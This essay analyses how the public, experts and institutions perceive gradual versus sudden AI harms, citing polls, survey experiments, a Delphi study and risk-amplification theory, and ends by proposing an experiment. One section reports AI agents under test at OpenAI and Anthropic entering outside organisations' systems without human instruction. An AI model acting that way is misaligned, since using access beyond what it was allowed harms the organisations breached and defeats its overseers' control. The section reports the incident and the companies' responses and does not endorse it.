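Journalists often write that AI systems think, decide or want things. Such language might supply the missing cue if it makes AI seem like an agent with aims. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 people in the United States. Most of them read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on YouTube. One version of the language-model text described how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

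Before and after reading, participants answered questions that included whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI systems. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the wording on fears of losing control, but it was inconclusive for language models alone. Participants read for well under an hour, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect from years of similar news stories.

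Another 97 participants read articles that warned of AI catastrophes. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the results on losing control were inconclusive. Even a clear change would have been hard to interpret, because the statements about control differed before and after the reading and there was no comparison group. Hou and colleagues conclude that content may matter more than style, such as calling the AI "it" or "he". If so, a warning about gradual loss of agency would have to explain how the loss happens.

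### Expected position and missing cues

The gradual loss of personal agency should score low on dread and fairly high on the unknown dimension, close to loss of skill. Its dread score could rise if people thought of someone who cannot choose a meal without asking a chatbot, since that looks like an addiction, which suggests a loss of control. The loss of institutional agency should score high on both dimensions when people rate it as a whole, which would put it near radioactive waste. A typical step towards it should score about average on dread.

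The second estimate is probably the better guide to everyday concern, because people encounter the steps far more often than the theory. A persuasive description of the whole could still evoke dread if people also accept that the steps lead there.

Gradual loss of agency is not abrupt. Only the benefits are immediate, and people sometimes give thumbs-up ratings to conversations that put their agency at risk. The loss also mostly lacks intention and immorality, though these are the two cues most likely to appear later. If documents showed that a company had deliberately made its users dependent, or that a government had automated its police so that no officer could refuse an order, people would have a human culprit with a motive, even if the loss of agency were no larger than before.

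## Testing the placement against public reaction

If the three harms are placed correctly, people should worry less about a gradual AI harm with a low dread score and few alarm cues than about a sudden one, and should want less regulation of it. For example, a slow decline in junior hiring should worry them less than mass layoffs, and a slow loss of trust in evidence should worry them less than an AI takeover. The loss of institutional agency is a partial exception, because people should dread it if they picture the whole process and not just the next step.

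Polls, survey experiments, a panel of experts and responses to recent incidents each test part of this prediction, and the poll results fit it poorly.

### Present harms against extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from the harms that AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

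In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. They rated present harms higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact.

Reading about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The main sign that it distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment did not replicate it.

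Human extinction is about as dreadful as a hazard can be, so it should rank far above biased software on the dread dimension. Existential risks are also more distant and speculative than present harms, and Gilbert's essay predicts that distance calms people. The result therefore fits the four alarm cues better than it fits dread. However, these experiments did not compare slow harms with sudden ones, since the present harms included deepfakes, which are events, as well as job losses, which may be a trend.

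Oddly, participants rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of the harms AI does now. Respondents to the German survey similarly rated "destroys humanity" as less risky than the loss of many jobs. Participants may have rated the catastrophe lower because they did not believe it would happen, although the question asked them to suppose that it had.

### Sixteen concerns in order

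A smaller survey included more of the slow harms. In October 2025, the organisation Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible effects of AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned), as Travis M. describes in *Study Report*. The table shows some of the results. The last column is an interpretation of the definitions that participants saw.

| Rank | Concern | How the harm arrives |
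|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Separate fakes and a wider loss of trust |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | One victim at a time |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Lasting surveillance |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | Pace not stated |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Attacks |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Gradually |
| 11 | Inequality | Gradually |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Pace not stated |
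| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Pace not stated |

The seventh item is close to the gradual loss of agency, since it is defined as AI systems controlling "more and more functions and aspects of society". It ranked above superintelligence, the kind of AI that might seize control suddenly. The order in the middle of the list is uncertain, because only the top three concerns were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve. Still, participants were on average at least somewhat concerned about every item except the suffering of AI systems, including the slow harms.

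The top three concerns all involve people using AI against other people, which fits the intentional cue. Autonomous weapons also fit it and are far deadlier than scams, but they ranked only sixth.

Misinformation's first-place ranking is weak evidence of alarm about epistemic decline. The definition combined deepfakes and bot networks with the loss of public trust, and the longer description began with a hoax about an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana, so participants could have been reacting to the hoax. Low-quality content, which is closer to the loss of variety, ranked 14th, about where a harm with so little dread should rank.

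Half of the participants read only the one-sentence definitions, and the other half also read longer descriptions with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Vivid details may have little effect on people with settled views, and about three-quarters of the participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

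People who worried about one effect of AI tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was .48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variance. Part of the concern about job loss or ceding control may therefore be unease about AI in general.

### The polls of 2026

A national poll from October 2026, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, had similar results. The Pulse of NH reports them in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

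| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who see a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Handing personal decisions to a chatbot should score low on dread, yet majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, and 67 percent of people under 50, saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to decide for themselves. However, the question describes the end result of a gradual process, and asking a chatbot what to cook tonight would presumably worry far fewer people.

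"High risk" may also mean only "likely", since someone can expect people to lean heavily on chatbots and not mind very much. For extinction, whether a majority or a minority of Americans seem worried depends on whether the pollster asks if it is possible, concerning or a high risk. A third saw a high risk of it, but in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month in which most Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity.

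Chapman University's annual survey of American fears is closer to the psychometric method, because it covers AI alongside many other hazards. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that harm from AI to the political process ranked third and harm to the economy seventh. AI replacing people at work was also in the top 25, just behind climate change. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that, of 1,221 adults who answered in April 2026, 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid of what AI might do to politics, and 49.7 percent of what it might do to the economy. The margin of error for a sample of that size is almost three points, so third and seventh place are practically tied.

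Marketplace reported that fears of AI had entered the top ten for the first time. But this was also the first edition of the survey with questions specifically about AI, according to Gazzetta.gr, so the ranking cannot show that these fears have grown.

The top fear was corrupt government officials, at 61.1 percent, as it has been for years. Corruption is intentional and immoral but not abrupt, although it keeps producing scandals. Fear of another world war rose from sixth place in 2025 to second, and Christopher Bader, one of the survey's leaders, links the rise to the conflict with Iran. Events can evidently push a fear up the list, but a long-running problem can also stay at the top.

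### Why slow harms worry people anyway

The number of people exposed to a hazard, which the 1987 map leaves out, could explain part of this. Job loss and misinformation could affect almost anyone, and the Chapman respondents ranked harm to the whole economy above the replacement of workers. But extinction would affect everyone and still came last in the ABC poll. Perhaps people also consider how likely a harm seems, and so rank a probable harm to many above an improbable one to all. The likelihood ratings from Hoes and Gilardi's participants fit that explanation. The German survey's results do not, because likelihood was not significantly related to perceived risk.

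Personal relevance explains less than one might expect, because people worry about AI largely on behalf of others. In Travis M.'s data, 43 percent of participants were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and only 2.4 percent were more concerned about their own lives. In the ABC poll, 57 percent said AI is bad for society, but only 49 percent said it is bad for them personally. The gap is much wider for jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27 percent of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. By comparison, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs.

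Gallup's measure of worry about one's own job rose seven points in a year, though. The increase could reflect the decline in hiring, the layoffs that employers blame on AI, or a year of news about both, and a yearly poll cannot separate these possible causes.

The most important explanation is that worrying about a hazard in a survey is different from wanting action on it. Dread predicts which hazards people want regulated, but the polls seldom ask about regulating particular AI harms. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Both results are about AI as a whole, so they don't show whether people want rules against a slow decline in hiring as much as rules against hacking.

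Research on public attitudes to AI has the same gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies, of which nearly 60 percent relied on surveys and about 12 percent used experiments within surveys. It distinguishes attitudes from acceptance, meaning willingness to use AI, but neither is the same as pressing a government to act. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition and measured support for AI policies, but their article analyses only capability, likelihood and impact.

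When Americans do act against AI, they seem to choose concrete targets. About two-thirds oppose new data centres, and opposition is higher when the centre would be in their own community. Marketplace's reporter describes this opposition as bipartisan and hardening. A data centre has an address, an owner and often a public hearing, whereas residents worried about graduate jobs have no hearing to attend. People also object to data centres for other reasons, such as pollution and groundwater use, so worry about slow harms does not fully explain the opposition.

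Individuals can also hold more concerns at once than institutions can act on. A survey respondent can be extremely concerned about sixteen things, but a parliamentary committee has to choose what to hold hearings on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe distracts individuals, but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

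### How experts rank the slow harms

If public concern about slow harms were only general unease, people who study AI risks might rank those harms much lower. In the Delphi study by Noetel, 272 experts rated the severity of each risk they knew about, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), for the years to 2030. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

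| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition to develop AI quickly | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

False information is about as severe on average as the others, but it has the lowest chance of a catastrophe. The experts seem to expect serious harm from it more than disaster.

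In this study, false information means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently. Another item, the loss of consensus reality, is closer to epistemic decline because it covers the weakening of a shared understanding of the world. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 21.6 percent included the loss of consensus reality, the same share as for dangerous capabilities. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent.

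Job loss also ranks high on some measures. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11 percent, even if governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective steps. Only four other risks stayed above 10 percent with those steps: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Most of the five would usually build up over years. The same steps lowered the estimate for competition to develop AI from about 17 percent to 7 percent.

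Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and reduced autonomy, came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only 20th by severity. One expert called it a process that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another chose the loss of human agency as a top concern because people would probably neglect it while they could still avoid the worst outcomes.

The severity scale may account for part of that split. Noetel acknowledges that it is easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the highest level than a gradual social change. The five-year limit also leaves out much of the damage from a harm that takes decades. For unemployment, though, the scale may overstate the harm. The catastrophic level, which includes a million deaths, also includes losses of $100 billion or more. One expert noted that a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 would reach that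 level by being out of work for a year, even if society were flourishing.

These experts specialise in AI risk and many volunteered, so they are probably more worried than other people who know the field. Still, they do not treat slow harms as minor, and their concern about information and jobs resembles the public's. There is little sign in stated concern that the public overlooks slow harms that worry specialists.

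### Signal potential and the amplification of risk

People judge risks differently when they react to events than when they answer polls. In his 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic described an event's signal potential, the degree to which people take it as a warning of something worse. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand railways, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have huge consequences if people see it as such a warning. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter rules and did lasting damage to the nuclear industry.

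The unknown dimension matters more for signal potential than for the demand for regulation, because an accident in a poorly understood system could reveal many more dangers that people didn't know about than an accident in a familiar one. Since AI scores very high on this dimension, incidents involving AI should have high signal potential even if they do little damage.

Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues built a broader theory around this idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). News of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, and each can strengthen or weaken it. Strong reactions then cause further effects, such as lawsuits, lost sales and new laws. After scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine in 1987, four people died and 249 showed signs of contamination, but about 112,000 lined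 up for radiation checks.

Attenuation is the reverse, in which a serious hazard gets less attention than its damage justifies. Smoking and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, are common examples. Slow harms seem prone to it because journalists usually need an event to report and lawyers usually need a client to represent. Publishing a statistic can help by giving journalists an event. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their 19 percent figure in August 2026, a change that had been under way for years became news.

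The theory describes reactions better than it predicts them, because it does not specify in advance which hazards people will amplify. It also needs an independent estimate of how serious a hazard is. Gradual AI harms have no agreed estimate, so nobody can yet show that society is attenuating them.

### Intrusions by AI agents and the slow fall in hiring

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

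The companies responded within weeks. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, and by 20 July the company had found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, 36 days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) described a similar pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

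The US government's response was weaker. In early September a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Later that month President Trump met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". The meeting followed both the intrusions and public warnings from the industry, so it was not purely a response to the intrusions.

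Slow changes in employment have no such calendar. In the payroll records, the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs begins around the end of 2022. A New York State commission is examining AI's effects on the workforce, according to WXXI News (2026) in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. That response is still an inquiry, almost four years after the gap began. But nobody has fully counted government responses, and general measures such as training schemes may have helped some of the same young people.

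The difference in speed is what the prediction leads one to expect, but several other differences could explain it:

- **The law.** Entering a computer system without permission is illegal in most countries, and hiring fewer graduates is not.
- **A company that can act.** OpenAI could pause its own training, but no single employer can stop a fall in hiring across an economy. One expert in the Delphi study argued that makers of chatbots should not have to protect call-centre workers any more than makers of solar cells should have to protect coal miners. Others may disagree, and meanwhile nobody clearly has the job.
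- **Proof of the cause.** A company can trace an intrusion through its own records. The cause of the fall in junior hiring is still in dispute.
- **The remedy.** Some risks that come from competition or the replacement of labour may need competition policy and labour protections, according to MIT, and not only restrictions on AI models. Such measures take longer than pausing a test.

A few intrusions in one summer and one labour market are also too few cases to support a general claim about how institutions react to events and trends. Public alarm may not have prompted the quickest responses, since OpenAI and Anthropic had their own legal, commercial and safety reasons to act.

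An abrupt event can also stay hidden, and it alarms the public only once someone reports it. Anthropic's faulty tests went back to April, up to three months before the company disclosed the intrusions.

It is also unclear whether the intrusions made the public more worried. Hacking topped the ABC poll's list of risks in October, but without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether it already did before July. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac University, says Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. Agents that break into systems without human instruction fall somewhere between the two.

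### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would extend the comparison of sudden and gradual job loss, in which one group reads that the jobs disappeared at once and another that they disappeared over five years. Half of each group would read that one company planned the losses, and the other half that many employers cut jobs with no common plan. The four versions would separate the effect of abruptness from the effect of blame, since both were present in the intrusions of 2026.

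Participants would rate the harm on the usual characteristics, say how worried they are and how strictly governments should regulate it, and then do something that costs them a little, such as dividing a real sum of money between charities that work on different problems. The prediction about regulation would gain support if the slow version led people to ask for less regulation and give less money, even if they said they were just as worried. Equal support for regulation and equal donations would count heavily against it.

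Such an experiment is affordable because detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, with the usual 80 percent chance of success, takes about 400 people in each. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had about 1,200 per group if the groups were equal in size. The same design could test epistemic decline and the loss of agency, although writing a sudden version of either without changing the total harm is harder.

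This kind of experiment measures what people do in the few minutes after reading a description. To find out how they react to real harms, researchers would also need to ask the same people the same questions every month, so that some incidents happen between surveys. A rise in concern that lasts only a few weeks would matter much less to policy than one that persists.

The useful measure of institutional reaction is the time between the first public evidence of a harm and the first action by a company, regulator or legislature. Researchers would have to record this delay for dozens of sudden and gradual harms, along with whether anybody broke a law, whether there was a company to blame and how soon the cause was clear. They could include older hazards such as asbestos and radon, since the dates of the early evidence and the first rules are already on record.
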